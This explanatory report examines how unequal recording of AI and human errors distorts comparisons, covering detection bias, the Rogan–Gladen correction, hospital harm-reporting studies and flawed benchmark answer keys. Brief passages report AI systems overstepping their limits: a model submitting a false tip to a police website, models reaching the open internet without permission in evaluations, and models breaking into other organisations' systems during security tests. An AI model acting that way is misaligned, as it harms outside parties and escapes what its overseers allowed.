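# Unequal recording of AI and human errors, and its effect on oversight and deployment decisions

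## What does it mean for one worker's errors to be more visible than another's?

Many organisations now use AI systems for work that people also do, and compare the two by their mistakes. The comparison nearly always rests on recorded errors, such as log entries, complaints, incident reports and audit findings. These records omit errors that nobody noticed or that somebody fixed without reporting. If one kind of worker's errors are recorded more completely, that worker will look worse by comparison. Medical researchers know this problem well, because a disease seems more common wherever doctors search harder for it, and much of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from them.

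Suppose a clerk and an AI system at the same firm each enter 1,000 supplier invoices over three months, and the error log records 12 errors by the clerk and 30 by the AI system. A supervisor who distrusts the new software has been rereading its entries, but nobody rereads the clerk's, and when a supplier phones her about a wrong amount, she corrects it without telling anyone. If the log includes all of the AI system's errors but only a third of hers, she made 36 and is the less accurate of the two. The log could just as well be missing errors by the AI system. It may be paying plausible wrong amounts that the supervisor has missed and no supplier has queried, in which case it made more than 30 errors and the clerk's advantage in accuracy is larger than the log shows.

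The *true error rate* is the share of tasks in which an error occurred, whether or not anyone noticed. For some kinds of work, it may instead be the number of errors per mile or per note. The *recorded error rate* is the number of errors that reached a log, report or database, divided by the amount of work done. It depends mainly on the true rate and the *detection probability*, which is the chance that somebody notices an error, judges it to be one and records it. *Under-reporting* means failing to record errors that occurred, whether because nobody saw them, nobody thought them worth reporting or somebody hid them. A *false record* is correct work recorded as an error, which raises the recorded rate.

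### How an error becomes part of a rate

From the moment a wrong amount goes into the ledger, people and AI systems can differ in the pattern of their mistakes, if not in the number. A clerk mistypes a digit now and then, while an AI system that misreads one supplier's date format will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier. If there are forty such invoices, whoever keeps the log decides whether to count one error or forty. Similarly, Hanqing Zhao, who tracks security flaws in AI-written software, says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that with millions of developers using the same models, the same bugs turn up in project after project.

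Somebody then has to notice the error, and human errors can sit in plain view for a long time. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. In a random sample of 60 papers, the checker flagged 316 possible mistakes. Human researchers checked each one and confirmed 263, more than four per paper, though they rated only 86 as substantive. The true number is probably higher, since the checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted on purpose.

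AI errors can escape notice too. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site as if it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later, although the tip had been in the site's records all along, marked as spam. An AI developer has an advantage over the clerk's employer because it can reread past work in bulk. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes such a search for evaluations in which models had reached the open internet without permission, but one incident from January still went unnoticed until August.

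To call something wrong rather than just odd, a checker needs a *reference standard*, the answer or judgement against which work counts as right or wrong. The choice of standard can greatly change the error rate a check reports. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians and an automated reviewer checked the same AI-written medical notes. The clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and the automated reviewer in 24.4%. Since the notes were the same, the true error rate was too. Either the clinicians overlooked or excused many errors, or the automated reviewer flagged correct text, or both. A hospital that had software check its AI-written notes and colleagues check its doctors' notes could therefore report an error rate about four times as high for the AI, even if both sets of notes were equally accurate.

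Someone then has to record the error, and people often keep a list for only one kind of worker. AI systems sometimes invent legal cases that lawyers cite, and the legal scholar Damien Charlotin tracks court decisions about these inventions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The database, which he updates as new cases emerge, had reached 1,455 cases worldwide by May 2026. It doesn't cover fake citations in general, so it normally leaves out a reference that a lawyer garbles without AI. It is also incomplete for AI errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the database's American total at 1,058 in early June, when the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached their own warnings to 889 and 797 decisions, respectively. The librarian who compared these counts added that they include only cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it. Hospital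 staff also leave many of their own errors out of the reporting system.

Even when an error is recorded, it may not be attributed to the worker who made it. A software flaw introduced by an AI tool looks like any programmer's unless the tool has left a signature. Zhao's team at Georgia Tech traces each flaw in public vulnerability databases to the change that introduced it, and counts it against an AI tool only if that change carries the tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. By the spring of 2026 the team had confirmed 74 cases. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for the most, but Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that this was mostly because it always leaves a signature, whereas the inline suggestions of GitHub Copilot, another coding tool, leave none. He guessed that the real total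 was 400 to 700, extrapolating roughly from projects like OpenClaw, which has over 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code. OpenClaw's developers had stripped out most of the signatures, and the team could tie only about 20 of the flaws to AI.

People can also blame an AI system for an error it did not make. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a federal court in Missouri at first did not believe that typing mistakes and poor eyesight had caused the wrong citations in a filing. It later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source. Charlotin records the court's change of view in the entry for the case, but the case stayed in the database of AI errors.

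The last step is to divide the number of errors by the amount of work done, which is often unknown. Of Georgia Tech's 74 flaws, about 18 came from the last seven months of 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. AI-written code may have got worse, or there may only have been far more of it. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4% of the public code changes on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in a single month. For the court cases, the missing number is how many filings lawyers used AI for. A thousand cases would be alarming if it were ten thousand, and much less so if it were ten million.

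### Detection bias

When a larger share of one group's errors than of another's gets through these stages, the recorded difference between the groups is partly or wholly false. This is *detection bias*. The *Detection bias* entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in medical research, defines it as "systematic differences between groups in how outcomes are determined". Other writers use the term surveillance bias when one group gets closer follow-up, and *Surveillance Bias in Cancer Risk After Unrelated Medical Conditions* notes that the two terms are often synonyms. Ascertainment bias is somewhat broader. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* entry applies the term to any way of collecting data that makes some people more likely than others to end up in the results, including closer screening of one group. These distinctions hardly matter when comparing error rates.

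Blood clots after severe brain injury make a good illustration. Patients who cannot move for a long time tend to form clots in the deep veins of the legs. Many of these clots cause no symptoms, so the number that doctors find depends on how often they scan. Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, pooled six groups of patients, or cohorts, and looked at how many of those on clot-preventing drugs had a recorded clot:

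| When doctors scanned | Cohorts | Patients with a recorded clot |
|---|---|---|
| Only on suspicion | 4 | 5.5% |
| Routinely, around day 7 | 1 | 15.1% |
| Routinely, twice a week | 1 | 20.7% |

Mohan and colleagues call the spread a measurement artefact. Much of it probably is, but the patients and hospitals also differed, so the gradient is suggestive rather than conclusive. The day-7 figure comes from 64 patients at a single Toronto hospital, and the twice-weekly figure comes from a trial on several continents. Most of the patients whom doctors scanned only when they suspected a clot come from two large studies that drew on the same North American trauma registry. One of those studies excluded people with severe injuries elsewhere in the body, who may well be more prone to clots.

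The university hospital in Dresden gives a closer comparison because it changed its own practice. It used to scan patients with a certain kind of knee fracture for clots before surgery only if a doctor suspected one, but in August 2020 it began scanning them routinely. Herold, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures*, found clots with 3.7% of 246 fractures under the old practice and with 20.0% of the 205 fractures scanned under the new one. Of the 41 clots in the second group, 28 had caused no symptoms. Without those, the rate falls to about 6%, which is close to the old figure given how few clots are involved. The two groups come from different years, and some patients missed their scan while the hospital was introducing the routine, but neither seems likely to explain a fivefold rise. Herold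 and colleagues also attribute the rise to routine scanning.

Unequal visibility can reverse a ranking. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, compared 2,786 American hospitals on their rates of clots after surgery, a measure that was about to affect hospital payments. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least (32 scans per 1,000 patients) recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, while the quarter that scanned most (167 per 1,000) recorded 13.5. Hospitals with the most accreditations and other marks of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest, but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). Sicker patients may explain part of this, since they get more scans and more clots, and the risk adjustment may not have fully corrected for that. Even so, a patient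 who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might well have chosen one that scanned fewer patients.

A group that is examined less often can seem healthier than it is. Catalog of Bias mentions a study in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk of one common skin cancer, until the researchers saw that smokers had had fewer skin examinations. Outcomes that are hard to miss, such as deaths, can sometimes hint at unrecorded cases. Assareh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Incidences and variations of hospital acquired venous thromboembolism in Australian hospitals*, found that hospitals with fewer recorded clots tended to have more deaths per recorded clot. One explanation they offer is that smaller hospitals miss or fail to report mild cases, so the recorded cases are mostly dangerous ones. Worse treatment in those hospitals would produce the same pattern, so a high death rate per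 recorded clot is a reason to suspect missing cases but doesn't prove there are any.

Besides scanning schedules, another cause is that an assessor who knows which group a case belongs to may look harder or judge more strictly. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Matthews and Núñez, 2025) links detection bias to this kind of knowledge. The supervisor in the invoice firm is in this position because she knows which entries came from the software.

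### The question and its mirror image

AI systems may look worse than they are because people watch them more closely. Software can keep a copy of everything it produces, managers tend to check a new tool more than an old colleague, and a lawyer can be listed in a public database for a fake citation if AI wrote it. AI systems may equally look better than they are, because their errors are plausible, are not identifiable as AI errors, or occur where nobody checks. Both can be true of the same system at different stages, so the net direction of the distortion has to be established in each setting. Its size depends on how many errors are missed and how many are falsely recorded for both AI and human workers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives an exact formula for it.

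To decide whom to *deploy*, the firm needs the true error rates and some idea of what each error costs, because a wrong payment costs money whether or not anyone logs it. The clerk made 36 errors and the AI system made 30, which is close enough that price or speed might reasonably decide the choice. To decide whom to *check*, the firm needs to know how many errors a reviewer would catch that would otherwise be missed. Some of the clerk's 24 unlogged errors are presumably still in the ledger, so an hour spent rereading her invoices would probably turn up new ones. That isn't a reason for the supervisor to stop reading the AI system's entries. Its errors are in the log because the supervisor reads them, and if she checked the clerk's work instead, the AI system's recorded error rate would fall even though its work was no more accurate.

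## How far can unequal recording distort a comparison of error rates?

Leaving false records aside for now, a worker's recorded error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the detection probability. Dividing the AI system's recorded rate by that of the people who do the same work gives:

recorded ratio = true ratio × (AI detection probability ÷ human detection probability)

If AI errors are three times as likely as human errors to be logged, the log overstates the AI system's error rate relative to the human rate by a factor of three. Logging more tasks doesn't reduce this distortion, because the factor stays the same.

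In an invented example used throughout the rest of this section, people get 10% of tasks wrong and an AI system gets 6% wrong. The firm records half of the human errors and 95% of the AI errors. Over 1,000 tasks each, people make 100 errors, of which 50 are recorded, and the AI system makes 60, of which 57 are recorded. The recorded error rates are therefore 5.0% for people and 5.7% for the AI system, so the AI system looks less accurate even though it makes fewer errors. In the formula, the true ratio is 0.6, the detection ratio is 1.9 and the recorded ratio is 1.14.

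The opposite distortion needs only a different detection probability. If the AI system's errors are hard to spot and just 30% of them reach the log, its recorded rate is 1.8%. It then looks nearly three times as accurate as people, when it makes about three fifths as many errors. In that case the log at least gets the order right, but it would also favour a much worse AI system that got 16% of tasks wrong:

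| Worker | True error rate | Detection probability | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| AI system, closely watched | 6% | 95% | 5.7% |
| AI system, errors hard to spot | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Worse AI system, errors hard to spot | 16% | 30% | 4.8% |

Recording the same share of AI and human errors preserves the ratio between the two error rates but shrinks the difference. If the firm recorded half of each, the logged rates would be 5% and 3%, a difference of two points instead of the true four. Those figures are good enough for ranking the two, but a firm using them to work out whether switching to AI would pay for itself would underestimate the savings by half.

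### False records and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose the firm's reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of correct tasks, whoever did them. People complete 900 of their 1,000 tasks correctly, which adds 9 false records to the 50 real ones, so their recorded rate is 5.9%. The AI system completes 940 correctly and ends up at 6.64%. In general:

recorded rate = true rate × detection probability + (1 − true rate) × false-record rate

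Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-record rate) ÷ (detection probability − false-record rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it step by step and recommends applying it to each group separately when comparing groups. In the example, it gives (5.9 − 1) ÷ (50 − 1), or 10%, for people and (6.64 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1), or 6%, for the AI system.

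False records distort a comparison even when they occur at the same rate for both workers. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example with two groups whose true rates are 10% and 5%. If the records catch 90% of real events and wrongly add 5% of the non-events, the recorded rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, and a true ratio of 2 shrinks to 1.46. The group with the lower true rate gets more false records because it has more non-events. The distortion grows as true error rates fall. If the AI system in the invented example erred in only 1% of tasks, the log would hold about 9.5 real errors and 9.9 false ones per 1,000 tasks.

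Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through the same problem for AI judges (language models that mark other systems' answers) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their example, a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it for any system that is right more often. So even a judge that has the same error rates for every worker makes the gap between weak and strong workers look smaller than it is.

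### When the correction fails

The correction uses two estimated rates, and it can be very inaccurate when they come from small validation samples. Edwards and colleagues illustrate the method with 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The result is highly sensitive to that one false positive. With none in 32, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero.

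Impossible results like that do occur. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether the items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an estimate of the judge's accuracy was based on only three hand-labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. As Edwards and colleagues explain, a negative result means that the assumed detection and false-record rates could not have produced the recorded rate, so at least one of the inputs is wrong.

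A clean record from a weak checker is almost no evidence about the work. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI checker that found only about a fifth of known defects recorded none in one batch of work by AI transaction agents, where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can only rescale what a checker records, so when nothing is recorded it returns zero or less, however many defects there are.

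Measuring the detection rate once and applying it to everyone can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example in which two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a standard benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but an AI judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates put it 33.0 points behind.

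The shared correction failed because the judge was better at marking one model than the other. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by the probability that the judge marks a correct answer as correct minus the probability that it marks a wrong answer as correct. This difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. It was about 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma 3 had little to do with whether the answers were right. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any error in the numerator. When Fiedler corrected each model separately, the false result disappeared, but the 95% interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which relies more on the human-checked answers as the judge gets worse, put Gemma 3 ahead, though by about 15 points rather than 5.

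A firm comparing people with AI has at least as much reason to measure separately how often its reviewers catch each one's errors, since a person and a language model probably differ more in their mistakes than two language models do. If the reviewers miss nearly all the errors made by either the people or the AI, having experts check a sample by hand would help more than refining the correction further.

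Correcting for a checker's errors may hardly matter if the checker is reasonably good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers of scientific papers, using an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The main conclusions were the same with and without a correction for these errors.

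### Ranges and break-even values

Many organisations have never measured how many errors they miss, but someone there may be able to give a believable range. In the log without false records, the error rates are 5.0% for people and 5.7% for AI. If the firm is confident that it records between 30% and 70% of human errors, the true human rate lies between 7.1% (5.0 ÷ 0.7) and 16.7% (5.0 ÷ 0.3). If it records 95% of AI errors, the AI system's true rate is 6%, which is below the whole human range. The AI system is then more accurate, although the size of the difference is uncertain. If the firm may instead record anywhere from 60% to 100% of AI errors, the AI system's true rate is between 5.7% and 9.5%. That range overlaps the human one, so the firm cannot tell from the log which is more accurate.

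Economists call this approach *partial identification*, and Charles Manski has developed it since the late 1980s. It starts from assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute and reports every answer that fits them, rather than adding doubtful assumptions until only one number is left. Manski and Molinari (2020) applied it to another incomplete record in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so the test results alone were compatible with almost any infection rate. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were right, that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, since tests went mostly to people with symptoms or known contacts. Under these assumptions, the infection rate had to be between 0.1% and 51.7%.

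Even a range that wide can still rule things out. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by that date, and the same method showed that the death rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) relied instead on assumptions about how selective testing was and how many infections the tests missed. Its ranges ruled out the view, held by some people at the time, that the disease was no deadlier than flu.

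The assumption about untested people has a counterpart in error checking. A supervisor who rereads whatever looks odd can usually assume that errors are no more common in the rest than in what she rereads. That assumption seems safe for typing slips but less safe for an AI system whose mistakes look like good work, because an odd appearance may then be a poor indicator of errors.

It is often easier to ask how unequal the recording would have to be to change the answer. This threshold is the *break-even value*. In the example without false records, the two workers are equally accurate if AI errors are 1.14 times as likely to reach the log as human errors (5.7 ÷ 5.0). Above that ratio, the AI system is more accurate. A manager who can't estimate either detection probability might still be quite sure whether the ratio is above or below 1.14. If the firm records 95% of AI errors, people are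 more accurate only if it records more than 83% of human errors.

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) extends this to logs with false records. If two groups have equal true error rates but one has a higher recorded rate, the ratio of their detection probabilities or the ratio of their false-record rates must be at least as large as the ratio of their recorded rates. For example, if reviewers distrust the AI system and wrongly flag 3% of its correct tasks, against 1% for people, its recorded rate in the example rises from 6.64% to 8.5% with no more real errors. The condition is only a minimum, because a threefold difference in false-record rates may explain very little if false records are rare compared with real errors.

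*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) recommends publishing the break-even value next to any finding that rests on an unmeasured assumption. In its hypothetical case, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, but reverses 4.7% of its removals on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were undeserved, and readers can decide how likely that is.

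### The human answer as reference standard

All these methods assume that somebody can, at some point, tell which work is really wrong. Lee and colleagues, for example, treat human judgement as the truth. When an AI system is being compared with people, that assumption decides much of the result in people's favour.

Suppose, in another invented case, that people are wrong on 5% of yes/no questions and an AI system on 3%, and that their mistakes are independent. A firm uses the human answers as the answer key. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI system disagrees with the key on 77, on average. The AI system is wrong on 28.5 of these, and the person is wrong on the other 48.5. Both are wrong on another 1.5, which go unrecorded because the answers match. The AI system's recorded error rate is 7.7%, while the recorded human rate is zero because the human answers are the key. Nearly two thirds of the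 errors recorded as the AI system's are human errors, and a perfect AI system would still have a recorded error rate of 5%.

The measured error rate depends a good deal on whether the AI system's mistakes are independent of people's. If every AI mistake fell on a question that people also got wrong, the AI system would disagree with the key on 2% of questions, compared with 8% if none did. An AI system trained on the same people's past decisions probably shares some of their mistakes. If so, it would score better than an equally accurate system trained on something else.

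Actual studies are usually more careful than this and have two people answer each question, but a milder form of the problem remains. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, asked a senior neurologist, a pre-medical student and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 whether each of 17 symptoms and signs was present in 100 patient notes. The two people agreed on 90.3% of the 1,700 questions, and their shared answers became the reference. The neurologist decided the other 165, siding with his own first answer in 93 cases and with the student's in 72. Because the shared answers counted as correct, the neurologist's error rate could not exceed 4.2%, nor the student's 5.5%, however many findings both had missed. GPT-5.2 reported more findings that were not in the reference than either person did. A later review found that in some of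 these cases the evidence was in the note and the people had missed it, but Hier and colleagues left the official scores unchanged.

Rahman, Pechmann and Harris (2026), in *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, also found human errors by looking at where a model disagreed with people. Two trained assistants had sorted each message from a stop-smoking programme by topic, and an expert had settled their disagreements. The researchers trained a language model to do the same sorting, reviewed the messages on which it differed from the human labels, and corrected the labels that turned out to be wrong. Scoring the model against the original labels would have counted any correct answer it gave on those messages as an error. This kind of review cannot find mistakes that the model and the people both made.

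Neither study seems to have used unusually careless people. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found that a researcher working alone to copy data out of published studies typically makes errors in 15% to over 40% of cases. Having two people do the job reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Faulty answer keys have also made leading AI models look worse at physics than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-examine 308 apparent model errors from six benchmarks. They traced 194 to a defective question or reference answer and 95 to the grading, which left 19 real model errors. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same value.

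On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, correction raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the physicists examined only questions on which that model had failed every attempt, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. If the model had scored zero on those 86, deleting them would by itself have raised its score to 82%. Faulty questions stayed in if the model's answer happened to match a wrong answer key, which is another case of detection bias. The result on a smaller benchmark, in condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader before and after, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

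In software benchmarks, a faulty answer key can fail correct work or pass incorrect work. Many benchmarks use the tests written for a human programmer's earlier change as the key, so that programmer's own solution passes by construction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4%. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark were broken. Some of those tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers chose this second fault as the most common problem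 in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Correcting the key would therefore raise some scores and lower others.

### Errors that differ in severity

A single detection probability is an average over errors that differ greatly in how easy they are to notice. In the first example, the firm records half of the 100 errors that people make. Suppose that 20 of the 100 are serious and 80 are minor, and that the firm records 90% of serious errors and 40% of minor ones. It then records 18 serious and 32 minor errors, or 50 in all. Suppose also that the firm now checks the AI system in exactly the same way, but that 40 of the AI's 60 errors are serious. The log will contain 36 serious and 8 minor AI errors, or 44 in all.

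If the firm corrects both totals using the 50% recording rate it measured for people, it gets the correct total for people but estimates 88 errors for the AI system, which made 60. Most of the AI system's advantage disappears, even though the firm treated AI and human errors of the same severity alike. Had 55 of the 60 been serious, the estimate would have been 103, making the AI system seem less accurate than people. The firm would underestimate an AI system's errors only if more than 80% of them were minor, because it would then record fewer than half of them.

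A firm can also overestimate its detection rate. One way to measure the rate is to insert known errors, called *planted errors*, and count how many the reviewers find. If the planted errors are all blatant, the firm will measure something like 90% and conclude that people made 56 errors rather than 100. Another method is to run two checks and see how many errors from one turn up in the other. This works only if the checks are independent, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that an obviously wrong decision is more likely both to fail an audit and to provoke an appeal. If both checks keep finding the same obvious errors, the firm will underestimate how many errors it misses.

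The unit of counting must also match. *Catching One in Five* warns that its detection rate of about a fifth refers to patterns of defects, while the correction needs a rate for individual conversation turns. A checker could miss most kinds of error and still catch most errors if the kind it catches is one that an AI system repeats hundreds of times.

The remedy is to correct each class of error separately, which Edwards and colleagues advise whenever detection varies with a known characteristic. In the example, dividing the serious errors by 0.9 and the minor ones by 0.4 gives the true totals of 100 and 60. It also shows that the AI system makes twice as many serious errors despite making fewer overall, which the totals alone would hide. However, the firm has to measure detection for every class and for both workers, and some classes will be small. The AI system's log contains only 8 minor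 errors. Two more or fewer could easily occur by chance, and would change the corrected number by five.

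## How completely are human errors and AI errors recorded?

To correct a comparison of human and AI error rates, one needs a rough estimate of how many errors go unrecorded for each. Some of the best evidence on human errors comes from American hospitals, where federal investigators searched patients' medical records for harm and then asked the hospitals what they had recorded. The evidence on AI errors is patchier and comes mostly from developers' disclosures, reporting laws and public databases.

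### Unrecorded harm in hospitals

The inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG) drew a nationally representative sample of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Reviewers found 299 events in the patients' medical records in which care had caused harm. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each event, and received answers about 266 of them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, estimates that hospitals nationally failed to capture 49% of harm events. A further 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, which leaves about 35% (94 events) that hospitals had definitely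 captured. Hospitals therefore captured between 35% and 51% of harm events.

An earlier study by the same office, published in 2012, found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. The newer study's figure would be 65% even if hospitals had missed every unclear event, which is still a large improvement. But some of the improvement may come from counting more kinds of record. AHRQ PSNet (2012), a patient-safety site run by another US health agency, describes the earlier study as looking for incident reports, which staff file when something goes wrong. The newer study also counted other surveillance systems, which captured many of the events. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals had most often flagged the 94 captured events through a review of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). People's willingness to report what went wrong may therefore have improved much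 less than the overall capture rate. In the 2012 study, staff had not voluntarily reported any of the "never events", which are failures so basic that they should never happen.

The hospitals also explained why they had missed events. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists their reasons:

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
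| Staff could not tell it apart from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording it was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
| It happened after the patient went home | 4% |

(Fierce Healthcare gives 18% for the third reason.) By the hospitals' own account, only the 8% were plain failures of the recording system. Staff regarded nearly half of the missed events, such as known complications and side effects, as a normal part of care. Several hospitals required a record only when an event led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Many events therefore seem to be noticed but left unrecorded because someone decides they don't count. This evidence is not strong, because the hospitals gave their reasons in 2023, about five years after the events and after the inspector general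 had pointed them out. Some staff may have been explaining away events that nobody noticed at the time.

Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm events than temporary ones. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures, and teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events, compared with 46% at other hospitals. The inspector general suggested that teaching hospitals give more complex care, which may make harm harder to recognise. A teaching hospital could therefore look safer than another hospital on recorded harm even if its patients were harmed just as often. Because detection varies this much within one profession in one country, a firm comparing human work with AI can't rely on a single detection probability for human errors.

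Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 recorded events for which the inspector general had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Hospitals had told patients about only around a third of the harm events, according to TechTarget, so patients could not make up for the missing investigations by complaining.

### Reports that the rules required

The federal agency that runs Medicare requires hospitals to report certain infections. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also had mandatory reporting systems, mostly for a narrow set of serious events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that 15 of the 94 captured events had to be reported under these rules, and that hospitals had reported five of those.

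State rules covered eight events, and hospitals had reported one of them. With so few events, the proportion reported is very uncertain. It is also a minimum, because the inspector general counted an event as unreported when a hospital said it did not know. Of the seven events counted as unreported, two left patients with permanent harm and two contributed to deaths. The reviewing physicians attributed one of the deaths to a five-day delay in operating on a patient with dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not say whether anyone had told the state.

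Confusion over the rules probably explains some of the gaps. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it. The reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission, which made it reportable. The hospitals also voluntarily reported seven events that no rule covered. In total, they are known to have reported 12 of the 266 events, or about one in 22, to anyone outside. That total excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which are confidential by law.

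### Harm events and errors

These percentages describe harm events, so they can't be read as the probability of detecting a human error. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* explains that harm can come from errors and substandard care, but also from known side effects and unpreventable complications. Physicians who reviewed the records judged 43% of the events preventable. Even a preventable event often results from several people's decisions or a shortage of beds, so it can't be attributed to one worker the way a wrong invoice can.

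If 57% of harm events were unpreventable and hospitals missed 49% of all harm events, every missed event could have been an unpreventable complication, in which case hospitals captured all of the preventable harm. The same totals are also consistent with hospitals capturing none of it. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the totals alone are not enough to determine what share of preventable harm hospitals captured.

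Many errors do not harm the patient. A nurse may give a drug an hour late with no effect, or a doctor may order the wrong test and cancel it. A review of records for harm misses these errors, as well as any harm that nobody wrote down. People probably record harmless errors less often than harmful ones, although the finding on severity is a reason not to assume this. If they do, the share of all human errors in hospitals that is recorded anywhere is lower than the study's 35% to 51%.

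Outside medicine, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly chose between 5% and 10% of its draft decisions for quality review. Because the choice was random, the reviewed decisions should have been about as good as the others before review. If the reviewers had caught the kinds of error that the appeal court objects to, the court should have sent back fewer of the reviewed decisions. A 2019 study by Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, compared the two sets and found that quality review had no appreciable effect on how often the court sent cases back.

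Either the reviewers missed most of what the court found wrong, or they judged by a different standard. Either way, the Board's own record of errors would have been a poor guide to how an independent court would judge the same work. The result can't be used to estimate how likely reviewers are to detect an error, because the court sees only decisions that veterans appeal. But it does show that an organisation can regularly review a properly chosen sample of human work and still miss the errors that matter to outsiders.

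### What an AI system's log holds

An AI system that works through software can leave a kind of record that no human workplace has. The fullest public description of such a record is in an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The logs contained every action the model took, in numbered order, with the reasoning it wrote before each action.

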